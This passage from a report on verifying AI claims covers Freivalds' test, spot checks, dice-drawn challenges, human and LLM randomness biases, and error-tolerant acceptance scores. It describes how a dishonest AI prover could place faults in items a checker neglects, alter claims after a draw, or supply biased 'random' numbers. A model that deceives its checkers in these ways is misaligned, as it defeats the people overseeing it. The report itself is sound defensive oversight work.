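The false product passes in two cases out of four. Zhang and colleagues show that the bound of one half holds for matrices of any size and for any error. If *C* is wrong, then *AB* − *C* has a non-zero entry, say in row *j* and column *k*. Suppose the checker has tossed every coin except the one for column *k*. Changing that last coin from 0 to 1 changes the difference between *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* in row *j* by the value of that entry. The difference therefore can't be zero for both outcomes, so at least one of them exposes the error. Since both are equally likely, *q* is at most 1/2. The bound holds however many other entries are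 wrong, even if the prover chose them to cancel out, as long as it fixed *C* before the checker tossed the coins.

Adding up every row and column would not give the same protection as Freivalds' test. The false product with the rows (17, 19) and (12, 26) has the same row and column totals as the true one, so it would pass every time, while Freivalds' test exposes it in half of all draws. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) raises this objection to a well-known method that uses fixed checksums. Infinitely many wrong products satisfy those checksums, just as infinitely many wrong answers pass casting out nines.

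The saving depends on the size of the matrices. For two-by-two matrices, one round takes up to 12 operations and direct multiplication takes 16, so there is no reason to accept a *q* of 1/2. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, the number of operations is proportional to *n*³ for direct multiplication and to *n*² for a round of Freivalds' test. For ten-by-ten matrices, five rounds take up to 1,850 additions and multiplications and reduce the chance of false acceptance to 3%, while direct multiplication takes 1,900 and has no chance of false acceptance.

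The University of Washington lecture notes *CSE525* describe a stronger version, in which the checker draws each entry of *r* from *d* values instead of two and *q* falls to 1/*d*. With random digits from 0 to 9, a round for ten-by-ten matrices takes 570 operations, so two rounds take 1,140 and reduce the chance of false acceptance to 1%. People are unlikely to do that many operations by hand, especially since the numbers are larger than in the two-value version. A checker with a trusted calculator or spreadsheet can use it to multiply matrices of this size directly.

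Freivalds' test is more useful to machines that check other machines than to human checkers. *Maverick* (2026), a method for verifying LLM calculations done on someone else's computer, builds on it. But the test saves no work when *B* is a single column, because checking the product then takes as much work as computing it. Human checkers can borrow the idea of using coin tosses to combine many entries into a few totals, so that an error in any entry has a good chance of changing one of them.

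### Spot checks on a schedule

The conference organiser from the introduction checks one requirement at a time instead of combining them, and each check takes almost no effort. Suppose her list has 20 requirements and the schedule violates one. If she picks a requirement at random, she misses the violation 95% of the time, and she needs 59 independent picks to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5%.

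She could check all 20 requirements for a third of the effort and be certain. The random draws are wasteful because she may draw the same requirement more than once. If she crosses off each requirement after checking it, 19 draws reduce the chance of missing the violation to exactly 5%, and the twentieth reduces it to zero. Sampling therefore saves her almost nothing when a false claim may break only one requirement.

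The length of the list depends on how she writes it. Zhang and colleagues count 100 requirements for a schedule of ten sessions. Each session needs one availability check, and each of the 45 pairs needs two checks, one for sharing a room at the same time and one for sharing a speaker. This count grows with the square of the number of sessions, so a conference with 40 sessions has 1,600 requirements. She can avoid comparing every pair by sorting the sessions in each room by starting time and comparing each session with the next one, because if no neighbours overlap then no sessions in that room do. Doing the same for each speaker reduces the ten-session list to at most 28 requirements, if every session has one speaker. She can ask the AI system to do the sorting, provided she checks that it left nothing out.

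Sampling is a good choice when a false claim must violate a large share of the requirements. The organiser needed 29 draws to push false acceptance below 5% when a tenth of the requirements failed. If a quarter fail, 11 draws are enough, and if half fail, five are enough. These numbers are the same for a list of a hundred requirements or a million. Accidents sometimes cause such widespread failures, for example when a system reads every time in the wrong time zone, but a dishonest prover would take care to violate only one requirement.

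### Making one error show up everywhere

Babai and colleagues found a way to stop a prover from hiding a single error. They require the prover to rewrite its proof in a form where any false claim causes errors in many places, so checking a few places at random is enough to catch it. Computer scientists now call these probabilistically checkable proofs.

Rewriting a record can spread an error across most of its values. Suppose a record consists of two numbers, 4 and 3, and a prover wants to replace them with 4 and 2. If it writes down only the two numbers, half the record is still right. If it must instead write down the value of a line at ten points, from *x* = 0 to *x* = 9, the true record gives 4 + 3*x* (4, 7, 10 and so on) and the false one gives 4 + 2*x* (4, 6, 8 and so on). Two different lines meet in at most one point, so at least nine of the ten values must differ, and a comparison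 at a random point exposes the change at least 90% of the time. Longer records need polynomials of higher degree. Two different polynomials of degree *d* or less agree at no more than *d* points, so if the prover must write down many more than *d* values, a false record differs from the true one in almost all of them.

Babai and colleagues apply this to entire computations. The prover first writes out the history of the computation, in which any mistake leaves two records that contradict each other. It then turns this history into a colouring of a fixed network, where a mistake puts a forbidden pair of colours next to each other. There may be only one such pair among millions, so the prover encodes the colouring with polynomials, which spread the effect of a mistake across many places. The verifier reads a few random places to test that the values come from such polynomials and that no forbidden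 pairs occur. A false claim passes at most 1% of the time.

The time this takes grows only as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length. The logarithm is small even for a very long proof, but raising it to a power can make it large. For a proof of a million symbols, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, and 20 to the fifth power is 3.2 million, so the method may save nothing until the proof is enormous.

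People can't use this method unaided. They would have to calculate with polynomials, and the claim itself would have to be in an error-correcting code, since otherwise the prover could supply a perfect proof of a slightly different claim and the verifier would be unlikely to notice. Encoding the whole claim correctly by hand would be far more work than most of the checks the method is meant to replace. If the person leaves the encoding to the AI system, they get a long list of numbers and can't tell by looking whether it represents the claim they had in mind. Babai and colleagues intended the verifier to be a small, reliable computer. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) goes further and shows that every computation has a short certificate of correctness, but the result relies on cryptographic assumptions, and checking the certificate also requires a machine.

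People can still use one precaution from Babai and colleagues. A prover that works out entries only when asked could adapt its answers to earlier questions, so the verifier picks one of its questions at random, puts it to a separate copy of the prover, and rejects if the two answers differ. A person can do the same by repeating a randomly chosen question in a fresh session with the AI system, as long as the two sessions can't share information. This tests whether the answers are consistent, so the person also needs to check whether they are true.

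### Claims that have no cheap check

A designer can often make a claim easier to check by asking the prover for better evidence, but that evidence may be much harder to produce than the answer. Babai and colleagues give the example of testing whether a number is composite, meaning that it has divisors other than 1 and itself. Such a divisor would be perfect evidence, since anyone can check it with one division. But a computer can establish that a number is composite without finding one, and finding one may be extremely hard. A designer who insists on a divisor might turn away an honest prover that has the right answer.

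For other claims, such as the claim that a program contains no hidden flaw, no known kind of evidence makes checking easy. One input that triggers a flaw is enough to show that it exists, but showing that there is no flaw means ruling one out for every possible input. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. If somebody has planted a flaw that only one of them triggers, a billion random tests have about one chance in 18 billion of finding it. Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude claims about a program's behaviour on every input from their guarantees.

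Mehlhorn describes a task for which a correct program is easy to write, but no program can always supply evidence for its answer. The program receives a description of another program that is supposed to stop eventually, and has to report that program's output. It can run the other program and wait. But to justify its answer in every case, it would also need to recognise when the other program never stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs.

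Advice is difficult to check for a different reason. If an AI recommends that a company open an office in Lisbon, the directors can check the rents it quotes and whether the law it cites exists, but they can't write a list of requirements that is met exactly when the recommendation is good. Zhang and colleagues also exclude creative work and contested judgements because these lack a usable standard of truth, and note that checking a source doesn't show that the source is right. The directors may still learn a lot from spot checks, particularly if one fails. But if all of them pass, the false-pass bound applies only to the list they checked, not to the advice itself.

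### When a proof assistant should do the checking

Some claims have a precise meaning but need a proof that is too long for a person to check. If the prover can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program called a proof assistant can check it. For practical purposes, *q* is then close to zero, however long the proof is. The proof assistant has to run on a trusted device, since the prover could otherwise display a message that the proof is correct. The person should also look at the assumptions, because a prover could add one that makes the theorem trivial.

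The person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses what they meant. Zhang and colleagues warn that it may not, and that checking the proof would not reveal this. Suppose the organiser wants a proof that no room in her schedule is double-booked, and the AI system formalises this as "For any two sessions in the same room, if the first starts before the second, it ends by the time the second starts." This sounds right but misses sessions that start at the same time. It forbids two sessions at 10:00–10:30 and 10:15–10:45, but if both start at 10:00, neither starts before the other, so the rule doesn't apply. The proof assistant would accept a valid proof about a schedule that puts two talks in the same room at the same time. A better statement is that for any two different sessions in the same room, one ends by the time the other starts.

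The organiser is more likely to find this gap by trying examples than by rereading the sentence. She can make up a few tiny schedules whose answers she already knows, such as two sessions that start together, one session that falls inside another, and two that run back to back, which should be allowed. She then checks whether the formal statement gives the right answer for each. This takes only a few comparisons per example, but there is no bound on the chance of passing a wrong statement, because it may be wrong in a case she didn't think to try.

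The job is also harder for mathematics than for schedules. Babai and colleagues observe that a self-contained statement of a theorem in topology would include a good deal of textbook material on logic, algebra and geometry. A short formal statement relies on definitions stored elsewhere, and changing one of them changes the theorem. The person should therefore insist on definitions from a library that other people have examined, and read closely any that the AI system has written.

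## Drawing challenges that the AI cannot predict

The random-prime check, Freivalds' test and the organiser's spot checks all require the prover to fix its claim before it learns the challenge. If it knows the divisor in advance, it can choose a wrong product that passes, as it can with casting out nines. If it can change its claim after the draw, it can correct the one item the checker is about to look at.

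Zhang and colleagues treat any change to the schedule or its records as the start of a new review, and their guarantee covers only one review. An AI system that keeps resubmitting altered schedules therefore gets a new chance each time to have a false one accepted. If each review lets a false schedule through 5% of the time, the chance that at least one gets through in 14 independent reviews is 51%.

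### How predictable people are

The simplest way to choose a challenge is to pick whatever comes to mind. Psychologists have studied the randomness of such choices for decades, and Willem Wagenaar reviewed the early experiments in 1972. The consensus, according to *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* (Angelike and Musch, 2024), is that people follow patterns that make their choices predictable.

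People who try to produce random digits rarely repeat a digit immediately. They tend to follow a digit with its neighbour, such as 9 after 8, and they cycle through all the available digits too quickly, favouring those that haven't come up for a while. When they make up coin flips, they switch between heads and tails too often, which *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* calls the alternation bias.

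People also favour certain digits. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) cites four older studies in which 28.4% of 1,770 people asked for a digit chose 7. Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people want their answer to look spontaneous, so they rule out the ends of the range, perhaps the middle, and digits from an obvious series such as 2, 4, 6, 8. A checker who mentally picks an item from a numbered list may therefore neglect the first and last.

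A program can exploit these habits. *An improved modeling approach to investigate biases in human random number generation* (Angelike and Musch, 2025) used data from 830 people who each clicked 200 digits from 1 to 9, one every 1.5 seconds. Its model describes each person by three numbers: how much they avoid repeats, how much they favour nearby keys, and how strongly they return to digits they haven't used recently. The model predicted the next digit correctly 26.5% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. Without the third number, it was right only 15.9% of the time.

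That model was fitted to the same sequences it predicted, which inflates its accuracy, but Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues (2012), in *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*, got a similar result on fresh data. They had 20 students make up two series of 300 digits, with a seven-minute break in between, and used each series to predict the other. The predictions were right 27% of the time on average, and up to 46% for the most predictable student.

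In *Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models*, Bocharov, Freedman and colleagues (2020) asked 34 volunteers for strings of 1,000 zeros and ones, "as random as possible". Small neural networks trained on 100 to 150 of a person's choices predicted the next ones correctly up to 64% of the time, and did best when given only the last three choices. A few volunteers' choices were as unpredictable as coin flips.

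People may not become much less predictable by trying harder. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018) cites earlier research in which people showed fewer biases when they played against an opponent who profited from predicting them. But Bocharov and colleagues also collected over a hundred sequences from people playing such a game against a program, and found them about as predictable as the rest.

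Short sequences from strangers are much harder to predict. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) describes 21,975 strings of eight coin flips made up by 167 people, who were paid only if a program could not confidently identify their flips as human. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) tested two psychological models on strings of this length. Always giving the next flip a 50% chance of heads produces an average squared error of 0.25, and the models lowered this by at most 0.0012. A reduction of that size is equivalent to guessing about 53.5% of flips correctly.

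An AI system that reviews the same checker's work every week has a better chance of predicting her challenges, because it can learn her habits from past ones. In *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation*, Schulz, Baier and colleagues (2021) compared 300-digit sequences from 115 people. Given one pair of sequences by the same person and one pair by two different people, their method would pick out the matching pair 96.5% of the time. The personal patterns were stable over a week.

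None of these experiments used a large language model as the predictor or asked a predictor to decide where to hide an error. A stronger program might do better, although Bocharov and colleagues suspect that the limit of about 64% comes from the data, because many different methods ended up near it.

### What a biased draw costs

Suppose the host in the tasting test from the introduction makes up his sequence of tap and bottled water instead of tossing a coin. A guest who can't taste the difference but predicts the host's choices 64% of the time has a 1.2% chance of passing all ten rounds, about twelve times the chance he would have if the host tossed a coin.

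The organiser's case is different because the schedule is fixed before she makes her first pick. Predicting her next pick no longer helps the AI, but if it knows which requirements she is likely to neglect, it can put the fault in one of them beforehand. With 20 requirements, she needed 59 uniform draws to push false acceptance below 5%. If she picks the faulty requirement only 2% of the time instead of 5%, she needs 149 draws, and if she never picks it, no number of draws is enough.

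She can't do better than a uniform draw against a prover that knows her habits. The probabilities of the 20 items add up to 100%, so any bias gives at least one item more than a 5% chance.

### A procedure with dice

Dice solve the problem cheaply. The full procedure is:

1. Fix the claim. Print the schedule and the records it refers to, or save them where the AI system can't change them.
2. Write the complete list of requirements from the fixed schedule, before asking the AI anything about it.
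3. Number the list. Write down which throw stands for which item, which throws don't count, and how many rounds to run.
4. Throw the dice out of sight of any camera or device that the AI might use.
5. Put that one challenge to the AI and check the reply before drawing the next.
6. Record every throw, item and result, and keep the record from the AI until the review is over.

Step 5 matters most when the AI's replies are part of the evidence. If the AI sees all the questions at once, it can invent answers that need only agree with one another. If the person asks them one at a time, the AI has to answer each question without knowing the later ones.

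Suppose the list has 37 items and the organiser has two ten-sided dice, one red and one white, each numbered 0 to 9. The red die gives the tens digit and the white die gives the units digit, so a roll has 100 equally likely results, from 00 to 99.

| Throw | What it means |
|---|---|
| 01 to 37 | Check the item with that number |
| 38 to 74 | Subtract 37 and check the item with the resulting number |
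| 75 to 99, and 00 | Throw both dice again |

A red 5 and a white 2 make 52, which stands for item 15. A red 8 and a white 1 make 81, so she throws again. Each item has two of the 74 valid results, so each comes up with probability 1/37. She needs 1.35 throws per draw on average, compared with 2.7 if she accepted only 01 to 37. To avoid subtraction mistakes, she can write both numbers next to each item before she starts (15 and 52 next to item 15).

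Rejecting a quarter of the throws keeps all 37 items equally likely. If she instead subtracted 74 from the results above 74, counting 00 as 100, items 1 to 26 would each have three results and items 27 to 37 only two. An AI that knew the rule would put its fault in one of the last eleven items, where each draw finds it with probability 2% instead of 2.7%, so she would need 149 draws instead of 110. She must also rethrow both dice after a rejected result. If she kept a red 7 from a rejected 78 and rethrew only the white die, results from 70 to 74 would come up too often.

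A person without dice can't simply compute random numbers in their head. Blum and Vempala propose a mental procedure that doubles the length of a string of random digits, but they call it only a candidate, and the original digits still have to come from a truly random source.

### Following a suspicion

If the AI is vague about one room during a review, the organiser may be right to look into it. But the AI's answers may also have steered her towards that room and away from the real fault, so when she chooses the question herself, there is no known upper limit on the chance that the AI passes despite a fault.

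Zhang and colleagues offer a way to follow suspicions and keep a guarantee, which they call an anchored construction. Before each round, the checker fixes a probability λ of drawing an item at random from the complete list. The rest of the time, she asks whatever she likes. Suppose a random draw exposes a false claim with probability at least ρ. Even if her own questions never find anything, each round exposes the claim with probability at least λρ, so

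*q* = 1 − λρ.

If a false claim breaks at least a quarter of the requirements, ρ is 1/4. If she also draws at random half the time, λ is 1/2 and *q* is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. She then needs 23 passed rounds to push false acceptance below 5%, compared with 11 if every round is random. Her own questions may well expose a fault much sooner, but the bound assumes they find none. A failed check leads to rejection whether she chose it herself or drew it at random.

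A checker needs many more passed checks when a false claim may break only one requirement. Zhang and colleagues consider a list of 100 requirements, with random draws in one round out of five and a checker who carries out at least 90% of checks correctly. She would need 1,663 passed checks, or 332 if she drew at random in every round.

To use the method, she can roll a die before each round and draw a question from the list if the number is even. The proof assumes that the AI sees only the question, not how she chose it. She should therefore pick her own questions from the same list, word them the same way, and not explain her suspicions. This precaution matters less for the schedule, because checking it against the original records will expose a broken requirement whatever the AI replies.

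If the questioner doesn't need to hide which questions are random, using a fixed number of random questions is simpler and slightly better. With 11 random draws and 12 questions of her own, the false acceptance rate is at most 4.2%, compared with 4.6% for 23 mixed rounds.

### How draws go wrong

The following mistakes can each undo the guarantee. The person running the review can often spot them from the record.

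| Mistake | What it does | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing old challenges | The AI can prepare the items it has already met | It passes old questions but fails new ones |
| Letting the AI write the list | It can leave out the requirement that it breaks, and then no draw will find it | The length is wrong, for example fewer than 45 pairs compared for ten sessions |
| Throwing again after an inconvenient draw | The AI can hide a fault in an item that is tedious to check | Tedious items hardly ever appear in the record, or there are far more than 1.35 throws per draw |
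| Letting the AI change the claim during the review | It can repair whatever the checker asks about | The current version differs from the saved copy |
| Asking the AI for a random number | It can choose its own challenge | The same numbers keep coming up, or there is no sign at all |

Rethrowing to avoid an item weakens the check more than it seems to. If the organiser rethrows once whenever she draws one tedious item out of 37, that item's chance of being checked in a given round falls from 1 in 37 to 1 in 1,369. She would then need 4,100 draws instead of 110 to have the same chance of checking it at least once.

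A person who asks the AI for a random number to use in a challenge may get a predictable one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave 42 in 78% of 200 calls when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. When asked for one from 1 to 10, it gave 7 in 97% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. Five other model families were also biased towards particular numbers.

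Ansari computed the exact probabilities for 18 lines of openly available models. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made the model's choices less even in all 15 lines where he could compare it before and after. Tuned models almost never gave the first or last number in the range, and largely avoided multiples of ten. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) likewise warns against treating the output of such models as valid random samples.

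Giving the model a random-number tool fixes only part of this. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested models in a game that rewards unpredictability, and every model with such a tool could follow prescribed probabilities closely. But using the tool was optional, and some models stopped using it as their own prize grew. Even with a perfect tool, the organiser sees only the numbers that the AI reports, so a dishonest system could give her a list that looks random but leaves out the one requirement it has broken.

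## Setting the number of checks when the checker makes mistakes

Most of the round counts so far, such as the 29 spot checks for a schedule that breaks a tenth of its requirements, are correct only if the checker never makes a mistake. The host who writes down the wrong water in one round out of twenty needs a different calculation, which Zhang and colleagues supplied in September 2026. It uses the false-pass bound *q* and the checker's execution reliability *c* to give the number of passed checks to require and an upper limit on each kind of error.

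### What one passed check is worth

A checker catches a false claim in a given round if they carry out the check correctly and the correctly executed check fails. The first happens with probability at least *c*, and the second with probability at least 1 − *q*. The claim therefore fails with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*), and passes with probability at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The real false-pass bound is 1 − 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.525, for a check with *q* = 0.5 and a person who gets 95% of checks right. It equals *q* for a perfect checker and 1 for someone who never does the check correctly.

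The formula assumes the worst case, in which every botched check passes. The host's note-taking errors do less harm, because a guesser has a 50% chance of matching whichever water the host writes down. A host who accepted the answer without listening to it in one round out of twenty would reach the bound exactly.

### A running score

The checker keeps a score, which Zhang and colleagues call the evidence value. The score starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by *q̄*. A failed check ends the review with a rejection. To keep the probability of false acceptance at or below δ, the checker accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a limit of 5%. With *q̄* = 0.525, successive passes raise the score to 1.9, 3.6, 6.9, 13.2 and 25.1, so the checker accepts after the fifth pass.

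A score is more flexible than a fixed number of rounds because it can combine different kinds of check. If one check has a *q̄* of 0.2, passing it multiplies the score by 5. Passing that check once and the weaker one three times gives a score of 34.6, which is enough. With only two passes of the weaker check, the score is 18.1, which is too low. The checker must know the *q̄* of each round before asking the question. Questions that only ask for clarification don't change the score, but they take time.

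The first of the paper's two guarantees is that a false claim reaches the threshold with probability at most δ, whatever the prover does. The proof shows that the score for a false claim cannot grow on average. Suppose the score before some round is 10. With *q̄* = 0.525, a pass raises it to 19.05 and a failure reduces it to 0. Since a pass has probability at most 0.525, the average result is at most 10. The same is true of every round, so the average score over many reviews of false claims never exceeds its starting value of 1. At most 5% of those reviews can therefore reach 20, because a larger share would be enough to bring the average above 1.

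Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), he called it the theorem of gamblers' ruin: a gambler who starts with one unit and keeps betting to win the casino's entire capital is unlikely to succeed. The result holds at every point in the game, so a checker may look at the score after each round, choose the next question based on earlier answers, or give up early, as long as they never accept a score below the threshold.

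*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) points out that the threshold of 1/δ can be stricter than necessary, and a lower one is valid if the tester commits to a maximum number of rounds. A lower threshold would not reduce the number of rounds the checker needs here, because the score after four passes is 13.2, and a false claim can reach that score with probability up to 7.6%.

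### Why more checks reject more true claims

The second guarantee concerns true claims. An honest prover can also make mistakes, for example by citing the wrong record for a session that has no conflict. If, in each round, the prover gives an adequate answer with probability at least *a* and the person checks it correctly with probability at least *c*, a true claim passes all *n* rounds with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ. For five rounds with *c* = 0.95, this lower bound is 77% if *a* = 1 and 74% if *a* = 0.99.

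Each guarantee is a number below 1 raised to the power of the number of rounds. One is the largest share of false claims that can get through, so it should be small. The other is the smallest share of true claims that will get through, so it should be large. Each extra round shrinks both, so the limit on false acceptance sets a minimum number of rounds and the limit on false rejection sets a maximum. The rounds don't have to be independent, but *q*, *a* and *c* must hold in each round whatever happened in earlier rounds.

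Zhang and colleagues work through a case with *q* = 0.20 and an honest prover that always answers adequately. The person starts with a reliability of 0.985, which drops by 0.001 a round as they tire. The designer tolerates up to 10% false acceptance and 20% false rejection.

| Rounds | False acceptance, at most | False rejection, at most | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 1.5% | No |
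| 2 | 4.5% | 3.1% | Yes |
| 3 | 1.0% | 4.7% | Yes |
| 5 | 0.04% | 8.2% | Yes |
| 11 | 0.000005% | 19.9% | Yes |
| 12 | 0.000001% | 22.0% | No |

Any length from 2 to 11 rounds meets both targets, but some lengths are better than others. The third round lowers the false acceptance rate by more than three percentage points and raises the false rejection rate by less than two. From the sixth round on, each added round makes the checker reject more true claims while preventing almost no false acceptances. Using the score avoids these later rounds, because the review stops when the score passes the threshold of 10, which happens after the second round.

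Sometimes no number of rounds can meet the designer's limits on both false acceptance and false rejection. A checker with *c* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.5 needs at least five rounds to get false acceptance below 5%. If the designer also wants to accept at least 80% of true claims, this checker can do at most four rounds, because 0.95⁴ is 81% and 0.95⁵ is 77%.

The same reasoning shows how careful a checker has to be. The figures below are for 5% false acceptance and 10% false rejection, with a prover that always answers adequately. The paper does not list them, but they follow from the two products.

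| *q* | Example | Rounds | Mistakes the checker can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | An exact check of the whole claim | 2 | 1 check in 20 |
| 0.20 | The case above | 3 | 1 in 29 |
| 0.50 | Freivalds' test | 5 | 1 in 48 |
| 0.75 | Spot check, a quarter of the requirements fail | 11 | 1 in 105 |
| 0.90 | Spot check, a tenth fail | 29 | 1 in 276 |
| 0.95 | Spot check, one in twenty fails | 59 | 1 in 561 |
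| 0.99 | Spot check, one in a hundred fails | 299 | 1 in 2,839 |

A weak check therefore needs more rounds and requires the checker to make fewer mistakes in each. The students who added pairs of numbers got 3% to 10% of the sums wrong. If each check were one such sum, most of these students would make too many mistakes for anything weaker than an exact check, and some would make too many even for an exact check.

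Unreliable checkers mainly hurt honest provers. If *c* drops from 0.95 to 0.7 and *q* is 0.5, requiring seven passed rounds instead of five still keeps false acceptance below 5%. But the guaranteed minimum share of true claims accepted falls from 77% to 8%.

These bounds also assume that a botched check always passes when the claim is false and always fails when it is true. A designer who measures the two kinds of mistake separately may get better figures. If the person misses 2.5% of real faults and sees a fault in 2.5% of sound items, five rounds accept 88% of true claims and 3.1% of false ones, compared with 77% and 4.0% under the cruder assumption.

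### A review that cannot succeed

The organiser who drew at random from a list of 100 requirements in one round out of five and carried out 90% of checks correctly needed 1,663 passed checks. Zhang and colleagues suppose she has time for 20, which bring her score to only 1.04.

Her review never accepts any schedule, true or false, and giving her more time would not help. The guaranteed probability that a true schedule passes all 1,663 rounds is only about 8 in 10⁷⁷. Even if every draw is random, so that 332 passes are enough, the guaranteed probability is still below one in a trillion.

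A rejection of this kind is not evidence against the schedule. The review also ends in rejection when time runs out or when the AI's message breaks the agreed format. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the checker report which of these happened. They also suggest that a designer in this position improve the checks, the tools or the way the evidence is presented.

Checking all 100 requirements once is the obvious improvement, but the paper leaves the effect of the checker's mistakes in such an audit to a separate analysis. If any mistake can cause a false rejection, she must err in no more than about one comparison in 450 to accept 80% of conflict-free schedules. That error rate is hard to achieve, even when comparing clock times. She can tolerate a much higher rate if she rechecks every comparison that seems to fail.

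### Looking again after a failed check

Computer verifiers often don't face this problem. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026), five of the six families of tests in one group never reject an honest prover that follows the protocol, so a failure can't be bad luck and there is no need to repeat the test to rule that out. When a person rejects a claim, the claim may be wrong or the person may have made a mistake.

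Zhang and colleagues reject at the first failed check and don't analyse repeats. The following calculation is this report's own. It uses *c* = 0.95, *q* = 0.5, five rounds and a prover that always answers a true claim adequately. If a check fails, the person repeats it once on the same challenge and reply, and the round passes if the repeat passes.

A true claim now fails a round only if the person makes two mistakes in a row. If mistakes are independent, the probability of this is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, so the claim passes all five rounds with probability 0.9975⁵, which is 99% instead of 77%.

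If a claim is false, the challenge exposes the fault with probability at least 0.5, and the person then sees it both times with probability 0.95². Checking twice therefore raises the per-round bound on false passes, allowing for the checker's mistakes, from 0.525 to 1 − 0.5 × 0.95², or 0.549. Over five rounds, false acceptance rises from 4.0% to 5.0%, but nearly all the true claims that the checker's mistakes would have rejected are now accepted.

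Drawing a new challenge after a failure is much worse. A true claim passes just as often, but a false claim gets a second chance at both a lucky draw and a human mistake. It passes a round unless it fails both times, so the bound on its chance of passing is 1 − 0.475², or 0.774, and false acceptance over five rounds is 28%. Getting that back below 5% would take 12 rounds.

The organiser can recheck a comparison because she still has her records, whereas a host who made a recording mistake can't, because he no longer knows which water he poured. If she rechecks every apparent conflict once, her audit of 100 requirements meets the limits of 5% false acceptance and 20% false rejection as long as she errs in no more than one comparison in 40. Without rechecking, she could err in no more than one in 450.

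The list below gives other possible rules. The checker repeats the work on the same challenge under the first two and draws a new challenge under the next two.

| Rule, with *c* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.5 | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Five rounds, one second look after a failure | 99% | 5.0% |
| Five rounds, do each check three times and take the majority | 96% | 3.2% |
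| Five rounds, one new challenge after a failure | 99% | 28% |
| Eight rounds, ignore one failure | 94% | 4.8% |
| Five rounds, reject at the first failure | 77% | 4.0% |

The majority rule reduces both errors but takes at least twice the work, since the person must repeat every check, even one that passed. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves a general version for computer verifiers, in which the error after *N* independent runs on the same material is at most *e* to the power −*N*/18. That bound falls below 5% at 55 runs, far more than most people would do. The guarantee covers these repeated runs but not trying new candidate answers until one passes.

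Under a rule in *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026), the checker accepts if the share of passed runs exceeds a threshold. Ignoring one failure in eight is an example. The rule suits a task like the tasting test, where nobody can redo a round, but is a poor one for a schedule, where one confirmed conflict proves the claim false.

The checker has to set any such rule in advance, because someone who keeps repeating a check until it passes will accept every claim, true or false. Even a second repeat on the same challenge raises false acceptance to 6.1%, while raising the acceptance of true claims only from 98.8% to 99.9%.

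Restarting the whole review gives the prover another chance to be accepted. Sedoc and colleagues let their AI prover try again after a rejection, up to six times in one configuration, and gave it a summary of its failed attempts. They also suggest restarting until the verifier accepts, but warn that this cherry-picks the answer and makes the acceptance look more reliable than it is.

To allow a second review, a designer can split the 5% limit on accepting false claims between the two reviews. Each review then has a limit of 2.5% and a threshold of 40, and takes six rounds instead of five. Together, the two reviews accept at most 4.2% of false claims and at least 93% of true ones. This also works if the AI revises its schedule between reviews, as long as the checker resets the score to 1.

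### When mistakes repeat

All the figures for second looks assume that a person who misread an item once is no more likely than before to misread it again. Engineers who estimate human error in nuclear power plants have a formula for cases where this isn't so. In a 1983 handbook method called THERP, someone who would normally fail a task with probability *k* fails it with probability

*d* + (1 − *d*)*k*

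if they have just failed the previous one. The degree of dependence *d* is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. Applied to the checker who errs 5% of the time and looks again once after a failure, the five levels give the following results.

| Dependence | Chance that the second look repeats the mistake | True claims accepted in five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 99% |
| Low | 10% | 98% |
| Moderate | 19% | 95% |
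| High | 53% | 88% |
| Complete | 100% | 77% |

Even with high dependence, the second look saves about half of the true claims the checker would otherwise have rejected. It does no extra harm on false claims if a checker who saw the fault the first time is at least as likely as before to see it again.

The five levels were set by convention rather than measured. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them, yet engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimated dependence from the mistakes of students operating a simulated reactor. In the eight pairs of actions they list, it ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two students, out of 12 to 16, who failed both actions, and the actions were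 different steps of a procedure, not the same step done twice. The results are a reason to doubt independence, but they don't give a designer a dependence value to use.

Dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions were in different parts of the display. This suggests that the second check should differ from the first, for example by having the organiser go back to the original booking records instead of rereading her notes. Using a second person would probably be even better, but only if the two people aren't prone to the same mistakes. For example, most of the students who added 1,000, 40, 1,000 and so on got the same wrong total.

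AI judges share weaknesses too. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight LLM judges. Majority voting amplifies what most judges already believe, so a wrong answer that fools 80% of them is almost always accepted if enough of them vote. Iyengar also shows that, with many candidate answers, voting makes the accepted ones less reliable if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances. The judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on the GPQA science questions. Nobody has shown how often the same happens with people who check an AI's claims, but a designer who adds checkers should look at which false claims they accept, as well as how many.

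### One large check or several small ones

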